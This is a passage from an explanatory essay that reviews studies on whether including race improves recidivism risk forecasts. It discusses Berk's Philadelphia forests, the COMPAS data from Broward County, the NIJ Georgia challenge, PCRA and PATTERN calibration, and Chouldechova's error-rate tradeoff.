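The data covered 198 people who failed and 10,959 who did not, a failure rate of 1.8%. The agency's officials considered a missed failure about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. According to *Algorithmic criminology*, the forest correctly identified 153 of the 198 failures, or 77%, with 987 false positives. Of the people it flagged, 13% went on to fail. These results are much better than those of the earlier study. Unlike the earlier forest, this one also did better than a forecast that nobody will fail. With each missed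 failure counted 20 times, its errors add up to 1,887, compared with 3,960 for that forecast. However, the two studies differ in the outcome predicted, the relative weight given to the two errors and the number of people, so one cannot tell which difference accounts for the improvement.

Berk also points out that the two error rates behave differently when one outcome is so rare. If the forest misses 25% of the 198 failures instead of 20%, it misses about ten more people. Ten more false positives would raise the error rate among the other 10,959 people by only 0.09 percentage points. A percentage change in "error" means little unless we know which group it refers to, and the earlier paper does not specify the group for its 2%.

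*The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* then gives a reason to expect race to help little in any dataset. Race divides the population into large groups, while failures are a tiny fraction of it. Berk argues that for race to be useful at a split, the proportions by race and by outcome would have to be much closer among the people at that point in the tree than they are overall. This can happen, but the way the algorithm divides the data does nothing to bring it about. He concludes that "race cannot contribute much to forecasting accuracy over many trees".

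If race had been the only predictor in Philadelphia, it could not have put anyone on the list, however closely it was associated with homicide. About 19,500 of the 30,000 people were Black. Even if all 322 people charged had been Black, the rate among Black people would have been just 1.7%, far below the 9% cut-off for a harm ratio of ten to one.

The argument is weaker when the model includes other predictors. A tree can forecast failure only if its earlier splits have grouped high-risk people together, and failure is less rare in those groups. The cost weighting has a similar effect. If each of the 198 failures counts 20 times, failures make up 27% of the weighted total instead of 1.8%. So race could well make a difference in the parts of the tree where the forecast is in doubt.

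Suppose that 400 young men are selected by age and gun convictions, and 40 of them will face a homicide charge. Of the 300 who are Black, 36 will be charged (12%), and of the 100 who are white, 4 will be (4%). At a cut-off of 9%, a forecast that doesn't use race would flag all 400 men, because their average risk is 10%. A forecast that uses race would flag only the 300 Black men, which removes 96 false positives but misses four men who will be charged. If one missed case counts as much as ten false positives, the change is worth making, because the four missed cases count as much as 40 false positives, fewer than the 96 removed.

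The numbers are invented, but the example shows a problem with judging whether race improves the forecasts by the share of charged people whom the forest misses. Adding race improves the forecasts by the agency's own standard, yet the forest then misses four people it would otherwise have caught. Only white men benefit, because they come off the list while every Black man in the group stays on it. Berk returned to the treatment of race in later work, including *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), in which the algorithm is trained only on white offenders.

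## Do later tests with other data and algorithms find that race helps?

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin 2015, published in a statistics journal in 2017) cites Petersilia and Turner's 1987 chapter on California and Berk's 2009 paper on Philadelphia as evidence that race is important for accurate prediction. Neither is good evidence for that. Petersilia and Turner measured how much accuracy they lost by leaving out everything that correlates with race, and Berk argued that race could not contribute much. Zeng and colleagues then ran the test that both works lack, fitting the same models with and without race and comparing their accuracy on new people.

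### Prisoners released in 1994

Zeng and colleagues used data from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which followed 38,624 people who left prison in 15 states in 1994. They kept 33,796, dropping mainly those who had died, had served sentences of under a year or had left prison in an unusual way, such as by escaping. They described each person by 48 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person was 18 to 24 at release or had at least five prior arrests. The records had no employment history and almost nothing on education. Zeng and colleagues left race out of their main models because including it would have ruled out using the models in sentencing.

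The models predicted six outcomes within three years of release: a new arrest for any crime, for a drug offense, and for general, domestic, sexual or fatal violence. About 59% of the prisoners had a new arrest, but only 0.7% had one for fatal violence. Zeng and colleagues used eight methods to test whether race improved the predictions. Lasso and ridge are forms of regression that keep the weights small. Boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. The version of the support vector machine (SVM) used here classifies people by their similarity to others whose outcomes are known. The other methods were a random forest and three that each produce a single tree or list of rules.

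Zeng and colleagues then added three more variables, for whether the person was white, Black or Hispanic, and refitted all the models. The table shows the percentage change in AUC for the five methods other than single trees and rules.

| New arrest for | Lasso | Ridge | Random forest | SVM | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Drugs | +0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
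| General violence | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Domestic violence | 0.0 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sexual violence | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fatal violence | +1.4 | +1.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.8 |

These percentages are relative changes in the AUC. The lasso's AUC for any new arrest rose by 1.2%, from about 0.721 to 0.730, so it ranked about nine more pairs of prisoners correctly in every thousand.

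The eight methods and six outcomes give 48 comparisons. Race raised the AUC in 28, lowered it in 11 and left it unchanged to one decimal place in nine. The changes ranged from −1.0% to +3.8%, and 46 of the 48 were no larger than 1.5% in either direction.

The 3.8% gain came from a weak model, a single tree for drug arrests whose AUC rose from about 0.63 to 0.65. The lasso reached about 0.74 without race, so switching from the tree to the lasso would improve AUC four or five times as much as adding race to the tree. At least seven of the 48 comparisons don't show whether race helps, because the model was no better than guessing both with and without it. These were mostly single trees and rules for the rarer violent crimes.

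Zeng and colleagues call the differences negligible for most methods. This is fair as a judgment of size, but there may be a small real gain for the broader outcomes. Lasso, ridge and boosting all improved with race for any arrest, for drug arrests and for general violence, by between 0.3% and 1.2%. The nine results are about the same prisoners, so they do not confirm one another independently, but they are at least consistent. For domestic violence the same three methods gained nothing. For fatal violence, with only about 240 cases, the lasso's AUC without race varied from 0.59 to 0.74 between subsets of the data, so its gain of 1.4% could easily be chance. (Zeng and colleagues also write that race made the random forest less accurate, but by their own figures it became more accurate for five of the six outcomes.)

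Zeng and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no categories with the underlying numbers, so that a model received a person's actual age instead of an age bracket. For predictions of any new arrest, this more precise coding raised AUC more than adding race did for three methods: 1.7% versus 1.2% for the lasso, 1.7% versus 0.3% for boosting, and 2.7% versus 0.6% for the random forest. Some other models got worse with the new coding, in one case by almost 20%.

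Race may have improved accuracy so little partly because the 48 facts already contained much of the same information, since Zeng and colleagues could predict race from them fairly well. The study also pools 15 states, so race could have helped more in one state than the average figures show. And many forecasts can change even when AUC changes little, as happened in the invented population.

### Broward County and COMPAS

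Many later tests use records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica compiled for a 2016 investigation of a risk assessment tool called COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing any new crime and, separately, a violent one. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, keeps the tool's full workings secret, but its published outline of the violence score lists age, age at first arrest and subscales for violence, noncompliance, education and work, but not race. ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants, and because of that argument the Broward data became a standard dataset for such tests.

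The data cover 7,214 defendants awaiting trial and record whether each reoffended within two years. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, report that 2,036 of the 3,696 African American defendants reoffended (55%), compared with 1,435 of the 3,518 others (41%). But African Americans were also younger at assessment, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for whites, and tended to have longer criminal histories, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Young people and people with long records reoffend more often whatever their race.

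Rudin and colleagues used four methods to predict who would reoffend, first without race and then with it. These are the error rates:

| Method | Without race | With race | Change in errors per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.330 | 0.328 | −2 |
| Random forest | 0.321 | 0.318 | −3 |
| Boosting | 0.312 | 0.309 | −3 |
| SVM | 0.298 | 0.313 | +15 |

Three methods made two or three fewer errors per thousand people when they used race, and the fourth made 15 more. The model with the lowest error rate in the table did not use race, but this doesn't show that using race makes predictions less accurate, because the best of eight results is often partly lucky. Even if all 7,214 people had served as test cases, the standard error of a single error rate would be about 0.0055, or five or six people per thousand. The difference between two models tested on the same people usually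 varies less, because the models agree about most of them, but gains of two or three per thousand are still too small to rely on.

The SVM may have made 15 more errors with race included because of how it compares people. This kind of model calculates how alike two people are by combining the differences between them on every predictor. If race adds little information to the other predictors, including it makes some people who are alike in every useful respect look less alike, and the model then learns less from each of them. The extra errors could also be due to chance.

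The same paper also tests whether race helps predict a person's COMPAS score, as opposed to whether the person reoffends. ProPublica had fitted a regression to the scores and found a large effect of race after controlling for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues reply that the regression assumed a linear effect of age, while the scores appear to fall steeply with age among the young and more slowly later. When they subtracted an estimated age curve from the scores and predicted the remainder, adding race reduced the error by only 1.5% to 3%. They consider this reduction too small to show that COMPAS depends on race in any important way.

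Regardless of the dispute over COMPAS, the same mechanism applies to predictions of reoffending. If a model represents the effect of age poorly and one racial group is younger than the other, race will account for some of that effect and appear to improve the predictions, even though representing age better would have achieved the same improvement.

### When people make the forecasts

Dressel and Farid tested in 2018 whether people predict better when they know a defendant's race. Mallari, Tan and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat part of it in *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020). Dressel and Farid wrote a short paragraph about each of 1,000 of the Broward defendants, giving sex, age, the current charge, the number of prior convictions and any juvenile charges. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, read 50 paragraphs each and answered yes or no to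 whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they were right. Four hundred workers read paragraphs that left out race, and another group read the same paragraphs with race included.

Dressel and Farid found no significant difference between the two versions and concluded that race affected neither the accuracy nor the fairness of the predictions. In the version without race, the average worker was right 62.3% of the time. Mallari and colleagues ran that version again and got 61.7%.

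This is weaker evidence about race than a comparison of models, because it tests whether untrained people can use race in a few minutes. They might fail even if race carried useful information. The workers made poor use of the other facts, since the models of Rudin and colleagues, using similar records, were right about 67% to 70% of the time.

Hiding race also did not make the workers' error rates equal. In Dressel and Farid's version without race, workers wrongly predicted a new crime for 46.7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 31.1% of the white defendants who did not. Age probably accounts for part of the gap. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else, and its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for African Americans than for whites.

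Mallari and colleagues doubted that race had no effect on people's judgments, and ran a larger experiment with 1,600 workers and no feedback on their answers. One group was not told the defendant's race, one read it in the text, one saw a photograph, and one got both. The workers did not know that the photographs showed other people of the defendant's race and sex and a similar age. Workers expected 54.7% of defendants to reoffend when given no race, 55.1% with the text, 54.8% with the photograph and 53.1% with both. Only the last figure differed significantly from the others, and the effect appeared among female workers but not male ones.

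The drop is only 1.6 points, and the reported test statistic overstates the evidence for it. The statistic is about what one gets by treating all 80,000 predictions as independent, although each worker made 50 of them. In a further experiment, Mallari and colleagues controlled which race went with a profile, and women rated Black defendants as less likely to reoffend than white defendants. In the Broward records as a whole, Black defendants reoffended more often, so there is little reason to expect that race made these judgments more accurate where it affected them.

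### Parolees in Georgia

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice held a public contest to forecast recidivism. It released records of more than 25,000 people who went from prison to parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Contestants received the outcomes for about 18,000 of them and had to estimate the probability that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested again in the first, second and third year. The file contains only people whom the state had listed as Black or white, because the institute removed the few hundred others to protect their privacy.

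*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) compares the contest's winning entries with some very simple forecasts, and the comparison also tests whether race improves prediction. The contest measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). Giving everyone a probability of 50% scores 0.25, and perfect forecasts score 0.

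Each simple forecast gives a person the arrest rate of similar people in the first set of records. "Similar" may mean the same sex and age group, for example, or the same sex, age group and race. The difference between those two forecasts is what race adds once sex and age are known:

| | Sex and age | Sex, age and race | Best winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, year 1 | 0.21059 | 0.21001 | 0.19000 |
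| Men, year 2 | 0.18691 | 0.18664 | 0.15420 |
| Men, year 3 | 0.16168 | 0.16163 | 0.14630 |
| Women, year 1 | 0.19049 | 0.19015 | 0.17190 |
| Women, year 2 | 0.14617 | 0.14506 | 0.11960 |
| Women, year 3 | 0.12854 | 0.12860 | 0.11390 |

Adding race improved five of the six forecasts and slightly worsened the other. The largest improvement, for women in the second year, was less than 1% of the score. For men in the first year, adding race improved the score by 0.00058, while adding age to sex had improved it by 0.00405, seven times as much. The best winning entry was better by a further 0.02. The simple forecasts gave everyone a probability below 50%, so adding race changed no yes-or-no forecasts at that cut-off.

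The one bad result, for women in the third year, probably comes from small numbers. Only about 46 women aged 18 to 22 remained in the first set of records by then. Roughly a third of the women were Black, so the age group included perhaps 15 or 16 Black women, too few for a reliable rate.

Recidivism rates differed less by race in Georgia than in Broward County. The *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Report* (2021) by Team Klus, one of the winning teams, gives first-year arrest rates of 31.0% for Black parolees and 28.2% for white parolees. Part of that gap is due to sex, because women made up a larger share of the white parolees and had fewer arrests. Among men alone, the rates were 31.7% and 30.2%. Black women had a higher rate than white women in the first year, 22.2% against 19.8%, but among women not arrested that year, white women had the higher rate in the second, 22.3% against 17.5%. A model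 that learned the effect of race from the first year would therefore have been wrong about its direction among women in the second.

Race also improved the forecasts more when they included age. For men in the first year, adding race to a forecast based on sex alone improved the score by only 0.00013, less than a quarter of what race added when the forecast already included age. This is probably because the age mix of the two groups hid part of the difference between Black and white men of the same age. Since including age increased the gain from race, it isn't safe to assume that including criminal history, which these simple forecasts ignore, would eliminate the remaining gain, though it might.

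The winning entries used criminal history along with dozens of other facts. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 of the winners' reports, 23 of which gave enough detail to identify the most important predictors. Race was among the top five for one team, or 4%. Gang affiliation was among the top five for 70% of teams, age at release for 65% and the share of days employed for 61%.

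Race could improve a model's accuracy even if it ranked low in importance, and the teams measured importance in different ways. The contest also gave prizes for accuracy and fairness combined, and lowered an entry's score if its false positive rates for Black and white parolees differed. Teams therefore had reasons besides accuracy to think about how they used race. Team Klus set out to minimize racial and gender bias and submitted a logistic regression without race. It won a prize, so a model without race could compete, but adding race might still have made the model more accurate.

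The fairness prizes are also poor evidence because a team could equalize false positive rates by classifying everyone as low risk, which made every rate zero. *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*, by the team MCHawks, describes how the team shifted its predictions to reach this "trivial" solution.

### Why one dataset can give several answers

MCHawks also compared many versions of its model and found them very similar in accuracy. White, Rief and colleagues found the same among the winners, whose scores often differed only in the fifth or sixth decimal place. Equally accurate models can still differ in their racial disparities. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) tested eight algorithms on the Georgia data, and seven were right between 71% and 74% of the time. A random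 forest, a lasso and an SVM tied for the best average across six measures of racial disparity, but they differed on the individual measures.

Many different models can be almost equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon" effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now define the **Rashomon set** as all the models of some type whose error is at most a chosen percentage, often 5%, above that of the best one. They can measure how much each model in the set relies on race, for example by shuffling the race values among the people in the data and dividing the model's error after the shuffle by its error before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on race, and a higher ratio means that it does.

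The invented population shows how wide such a set can be. Here are four models for its second version, in which race is informative, with the probabilities of rearrest they give and their Brier scores:

| Model | Group A: many priors, few priors | Group B: many priors, few priors | Brier score | Reliance on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true rates | 60%, 35% | 60%, 28% | 0.2241 | 1.006 |
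| Ignores race | 60%, 30.5% | 60%, 30.5% | 0.2247 | 1.000 |
| Exaggerates race | 70%, 45% | 50%, 18% | 0.2341 | 1.022 |
| Reverses race | 50%, 25% | 70%, 38% | 0.2341 | 0.989 |

The first model is the best possible, and all four are in the set because none scores above 0.2353, which is 5% above the first model's score. The third model adds ten points to everyone in group A and subtracts ten from everyone in group B. For two people with few priors, one from each group, it predicts probabilities of 45% and 18%, when the true difference is seven points. The fourth does the opposite and treats group B as riskier. Its ratio is below 1 because shuffling race improves its forecasts. An analyst who fit one of these models and examined it carefully could report that being in group A raises a person's risk a lot, a little or not at all, or even lowers it, depending on the model.

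Fisher, Rudin and Dominici developed this way of measuring reliance across many models. Rudin and colleagues write that in their work on the Broward data, they considered all the models that closely approximate COMPAS and looked for the ones that depend most and least on race. These models imitate the COMPAS score, so the result concerns how COMPAS might use race, not whether race is needed to predict a new crime.

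Dong and Rudin applied the idea to recidivism itself. They plotted how much each near-optimal model relies on each predictor, and called the result a "variable importance cloud". According to Ning and colleagues, they found that the usual examination of one fitted model had overclaimed the importance of race. Ning and colleagues then revisited the question in 2022, in the following steps:

1. They fitted the best logistic regression to the Broward data, using six yes-or-no facts: age, sex, race, prior record, juvenile record and type of charge.
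2. They varied the weights of that model at random and discarded every version whose error was more than 5% above the best.
3. From the models that remained they took 350 and measured how much each relied on each fact.

For the last step, they replaced shuffling with a measure that uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Six facts can be added to a model in 720 different orders. The Shapley value of race is the average improvement from adding race across all those orders. Unlike the California results, it does not depend on which facts enter first.

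In the single best model, race ranked second of the six facts, behind prior record and about level with juvenile record. That ranking measures how much each fact changes people's forecasts, not how much it improves their accuracy. Ning and colleagues also examined the near-optimal models and report that they reproduced Dong and Rudin's main findings, including the overclaim.

A simpler reason to doubt race's second-place ranking is that the model uses little detail about age and criminal history. It divides age at 20, which puts 97% of the defendants in the same category, with 21-year-olds and 60-year-olds together. It also records whether someone has a criminal history but not how long it is. Black defendants in Broward County were younger and had longer records, so race is bound to stand in for some of the missing detail. This may also explain why race ranked second here but including it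 prevented at most three errors per thousand people in the comparison by Rudin and colleagues, which used data from the same county.

One weakness of the method is that 5% is a generous allowance when prediction is this hard. In the Georgia contest, a forecast that gave every man the overall arrest rate for the first year scored 0.21482, and the best winning entry scored 0.19000. Information such as criminal history, age and gang membership therefore improved the score by about 0.025. Five percent of the winning score is 0.0095, so a model could lose nearly two fifths of that improvement and still count as near-optimal. In the invented population, the allowance is half of the best model's gain over the base rate. Even if the set includes a model that does not rely on race, an agency still needs to know how close that model's score is to the best. In the invented population, the model that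 ignores race falls short of the best score by only about a twentieth of the allowance, while the two that misuse race fall short by most of it.

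## Does race tell us anything more once a risk score is known?

An agency can test whether race would improve its risk score, without building a new model, by comparing how often people of different races with the same score reoffend. If the rates match at every score, the score is calibrated by race, and a person's race adds no information about their risk once the score is known. Skeem and Lowenkamp explain in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016) that this kind of test is standard for school and employment examinations. An examination fails the test if applicants with the same mark later perform differently depending on their group, which is called differential prediction.

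### The regression and its two race terms

Let *S* be the score, let *R* be 1 for people in one racial group and 0 for people in the other, and let *p* be the probability of rearrest. The usual test is a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bS* + *cR* + *d*(*S* × *R*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of rearrest, and the right side gives each group a straight line. On its own, the race term, *c*, puts one group's line above the other's, so that group has higher odds of rearrest at every score. The product term, *d*, makes one group's line steeper, so each extra point on the score raises that group's odds by more. If *d* is not zero, the gap between the groups changes with the score, and *c* gives only the gap at a score of zero. Analysts fit a model with the score alone, then add race, then add the product, and check whether each addition improves the fit.

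In the second version of the invented population, the groups differ only among people with few priors, of whom 35% are rearrested in group A and 28% in the other group. If people score 0 for few priors and 1 for many, and *R* is 1 for group A, then *c* is 0.325, so the odds of rearrest among people with few priors are 1.38 times as high in group A. The product term is −0.325, which cancels *c* among people with many priors, where the groups have the same rearrest rate.

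In a sample of tens of thousands, even a tiny gap in rearrest rates can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. Suppose two equally large groups have the same risk score but their rearrest rates differ by *g*. A race-blind forecast gives everyone the average rate, so it is off by *g*/2 for each group. Using race to correct this error improves the Brier score by *g*²/4, which is 0.0006 for a gap of five percentage points and 0.0025 for a gap of ten. The improvement is smaller if the groups differ in size. For comparison, adding race improved the Brier score of first-year forecasts for men in Georgia by 0.0006.

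The test also uses only the score, and the facts behind the score may contain more information. If the test finds a racial difference, race may only be standing in for something the score records crudely, such as age, as in the Broward models. The test can also miss a difference. Among people with the same score, Black people might have a higher rearrest rate than white people if they are young and a lower one if they are old. These differences could cancel out, so the test would find nothing even though race would improve a model that used age separately.

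### Federal offenders under supervision

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when someone begins supervision. Officers use it to decide who needs the closest supervision and the most services. Its 15 items give a score from 0 to 18, and half the possible points come from a criminal history section that also includes age.

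The abstract gives the sample as 34,794 offenders, but the analyses cover 33,074. Black offenders in the federal data were younger than white offenders and more often male. To separate race from these differences, Skeem and Lowenkamp paired each Black offender with a white offender of the same age, sex and type of offense. They then counted new arrests over at least a year and on average almost three. These are the percentages arrested in each of the PCRA's four risk categories:

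| PCRA category | Any arrest: Black | Any arrest: white | Violent arrest: Black | Violent arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Low/moderate | 30 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
| Moderate | 49 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| High | 62 | 66 | 23 | 19 |
| Everyone | 31 | 24 | 9 | 6 |

Within risk categories, the seven-point gap between Black and white offenders in rates of any arrest shrinks to between one and four points, and among high-risk offenders it reverses. In the regressions, white offenders' odds of any arrest were 28% lower than Black offenders' without the score in the model and 8% lower with it. For violent arrests, which Skeem and Lowenkamp consider the less biased measure, the difference fell from 34% to 17%. Adding race to the score left their measure of fit unchanged to two decimal places for both outcomes. By the *g*²/4 rule, accounting for even a four-point gap would improve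 the Brier score by only 0.0004.

Skeem and Lowenkamp report that neither race nor the product term significantly improved the prediction of any arrest. This result depends on their strict significance threshold of 0.001. The test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.003 for race and 0.0011 for the product term, so both would easily pass the usual 5% test. The strict threshold is sensible for such a large sample, but the small size of these differences is a better reason to discount them.

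Matching also made race less informative than it would be in practice, where an agency supervises everyone, not just matched pairs. Among all 48,475 eligible offenders, white offenders had 19% lower odds of any arrest and 26% lower odds of a violent one than Black offenders with the same score. Part of this larger gap probably reflects differences in sex and age rather than race itself, because the PCRA has no item for sex and sorts ages into only three bands.

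The score was slightly more accurate at ranking white offenders by risk than Black offenders, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.71 for any arrest and 0.75 and 0.72 for violent arrest. This difference doesn't mean that race adds information, because a score can rank people less accurately within one group and still give the right average risk for both groups at every score level.

Black offenders scored 1.1 points higher on average than their white matches. Skeem and Lowenkamp divided this difference among the five sections of the PCRA, then repeated the regressions with each section in place of the full score:

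| Score in the model | Share of the gap in average scores | White odds of any arrest, relative to Black odds at the same score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.72 |
| Substance abuse | −3% | 0.69 |
| Social networks | 6% | 0.74 |
| Attitudes | 3% | 0.74 |
| Employment and education | 28% | 0.83 |
| Criminal history | 66% | 0.91 |
| Full PCRA | 100% | 0.92 |

Criminal history accounts for two thirds of the racial gap in scores and is the main reason race adds so little to the full score's predictions. Controlling for criminal history alone shrinks the racial difference in arrests about as much as controlling for all 15 items, while controlling for substance abuse alone does not shrink it. Removing criminal history from the PCRA would therefore bring the two groups' average scores closer together, but adding race would then improve its predictions more.

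### Defendants in Broward County over time

Skeem and Lowenkamp's regressions predict whether people were rearrested, but not when. Han, Greenewald and Shah also examined the timing in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025, since revised). Using ProPublica's Broward County records, they followed 8,690 Black and white defendants from their release and compared the two races within each of COMPAS's three risk groups. The median defendant could be followed for up to 27 months.

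Some defendants went back to custody without a new offense, and for others the data ended before any rearrest, so nobody knows when or whether they would have been rearrested. Leaving them out would waste information, and counting them as successes would be wrong. The **log-rank test** avoids both problems by counting each person only until rearrest, return to custody or the end of the data.

Suppose 1,500 white and 1,000 Black defendants with low scores are still free one day, and the police rearrest five of them. If race makes no difference, we would expect three of the five to be white and two to be Black. If two are white and three are Black, the white count is one below expectation. The test adds up these differences over all the days so far and divides the total by its standard error. A result far from zero means one group is being rearrested faster than the other.

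Han and colleagues calculated this statistic for every length of follow-up. With so many comparisons, some large values would occur by chance, so they shuffled the race labels within each risk group 2,000 times and recorded the largest value from each shuffle across all lengths of follow-up. They declared a disparity only when the real statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums.

The test first detected a disparity in the low-risk group on day 270, about nine months after release. It never detected one in the medium-risk or high-risk group. However, a gap of the same size would be easier to detect in the low-risk group because it has 4,541 people, compared with 2,337 in the medium-risk group and 1,812 in the high-risk group.

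The gap became detectable at nine months but may have begun long before. Suppose that from the first day, the police rearrest Black defendants at a rate 25% higher than white defendants, and that the groups are equally large. The log-rank statistic would be about 1.1 after 100 rearrests, 2.2 after 400 and 3.3 after 900. Han and colleagues' threshold for the low-risk group was about 2.8, so a researcher using it would find no significant disparity after 400 rearrests but would find one after 900, even though the disparity was the same throughout. The gap can also change over time, as it did among the women in Georgia.

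Han and colleagues then tested other explanations. COMPAS's low-risk group combines scores of 1 to 4, so Black defendants in that group might have had more 3s and 4s. Comparing people with identical scores weakened the evidence of a disparity but did not eliminate it (the probability of such a result by chance rose from 0.0005 to 0.033). The disparity also remained when they moved a random 10% of Black defendants from the low-risk to the medium-risk group and 10% of white defendants the other way. After they adjusted for further demographic facts and for the charge, Black defendants in the low-risk group still had a 25% higher rate of rearrest than white defendants in that group (margin of error 9% to 43%).

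They suggest that the gap may be explained by unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release, or possibly by differences in law enforcement. Their causal model does not establish either explanation. They assume that age and criminal record affect rearrest only through the COMPAS risk group, but two people in the same group can differ a good deal in both. The adjustment they describe covers demographic facts and charges but not the length of the prior record, so some of the gap may come from criminal history that the score captures poorly.

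Even if the gap is entirely real, accounting for it would add little accuracy. Over the whole follow-up, the police rearrested 23% of the low-risk Black defendants and 17% of the low-risk white defendants. Replacing the common rate of 20% with these two figures would improve the Brier score by about 0.0007 and change no yes-or-no forecast at a 50% cut-off. The calculation is rough because it ignores differences in how long people were at risk.

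### The federal prison tool

Race has a larger effect in the official reviews of PATTERN, the federal prison system's tool. The National Institute of Justice published the fourth review in August 2024. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, before the tool came into use, so analysts calculated their scores later from prison records. They tested version 1.3, the version that GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described in January 2026.

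PATTERN consists of four tools, which predict any recidivism and violent recidivism separately for men and women. The table shows, in percentage points, how each group's three-year recidivism rate differed from that of white people with the same score. An asterisk marks differences that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Tool | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
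| General, men | −6.6 | −4.3 | −9.3 | +12.5 |
| General, women | −7.9 | −4.4 | −9.9* | +11.1 |
| Violent, men | +4.9 | +1.3 | −2.1* | +1.4* |
| Violent, women | +1.6 | +0.9* | −3.3* | +2.2* |

A negative number means the tool overpredicts for that group relative to white people. Black men had a higher general recidivism rate than white men, 50.0% against 43.2%. But their average score was 13 points higher, which exaggerated the difference in risk, so at any given score they were less likely to reoffend. Black and white women had almost the same average score, about 20, but 26.6% of the Black women reoffended compared with 34.2% of the white women. The product terms were mostly not significant, so these gaps are mainly differences in level.

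For Black men, the race term is negative for general recidivism and positive for violent recidivism. A version of PATTERN that used race would therefore predict less general recidivism and more violent recidivism for them. The lower general forecasts could matter because only prisoners rated minimum or low risk on both the general and violent tools can earn an extra five days of credit toward release for every 30 days of programs.

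Such a version would be only slightly more accurate. By the *g*²/4 rule, accounting for the 6.6-point gap between Black and white men would improve the Brier score by about 0.001, which is more than in the other studies. Correcting the general forecasts for Native American men would change each one by about 12 points but barely improve accuracy for men as a whole, because only 4% of the men are Native American.

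Some of PATTERN's error may come from its simple point system. The general tool for men adds seven points for each younger age band and eight for each higher band of criminal history, as if risk rose in equal steps. If it does not, a more flexible race-blind tool might remove part of the gap. Changes in arrest rates since the tool was built could also contribute, but they cannot fully explain the error, because the tool already overpredicted for Black women in its development data.

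The institute calls differential prediction its leading concern about PATTERN. The overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points for one year's releases to 7.9 points for the next. The prison system is trying to collect data on reconvictions, which might replace rearrests as the outcome and reduce some of the gaps.

### Why a calibrated score can have unequal error rates

ProPublica's argument about COMPAS concerned a different comparison. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. It is tempting to conclude that the score lacked some information about race that would have corrected these mistakes. The first version of the invented population, in which race adds nothing once priors are known, shows why this does not follow. A tool that flags everyone with many priors has these error rates:

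| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 39% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 120 of 260 = 46% | 60 of 305 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 240 = 25% | 105 of 195 = 54% |

The false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A because more of its members have long records, including members who are not rearrested. Adding race to the model would not correct any of these errors.

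Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the four quantities in the table. Let *p* be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates (*p*), their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the tool makes no errors. In the Broward data, Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. (Ning and colleagues' figure of 55% for Black defendants is higher, perhaps because they counted reoffending differently.) With a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups, the equation gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and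 28% for white defendants. She finds that COMPAS is approximately calibrated by race, so a good part of the imbalance that ProPublica reported follows from the difference in base rates.

An agency could use race to make the error rates more equal, for example by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but this would not improve accuracy. Chouldechova calculates that giving Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping PPV equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks it is better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between the groups.

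Error rates also don't show whether a score overstates or understates a group's risk. The National Institute of Justice reports that, among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general tool placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the higher-risk categories. For the violent tool, the figures were 47% and 29%. Black men have the higher false positive rate on both tools, but at a given score the general tool overstates their risk relative to white men and the violent tool understates it.

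## Does race predict crime, or arrest?

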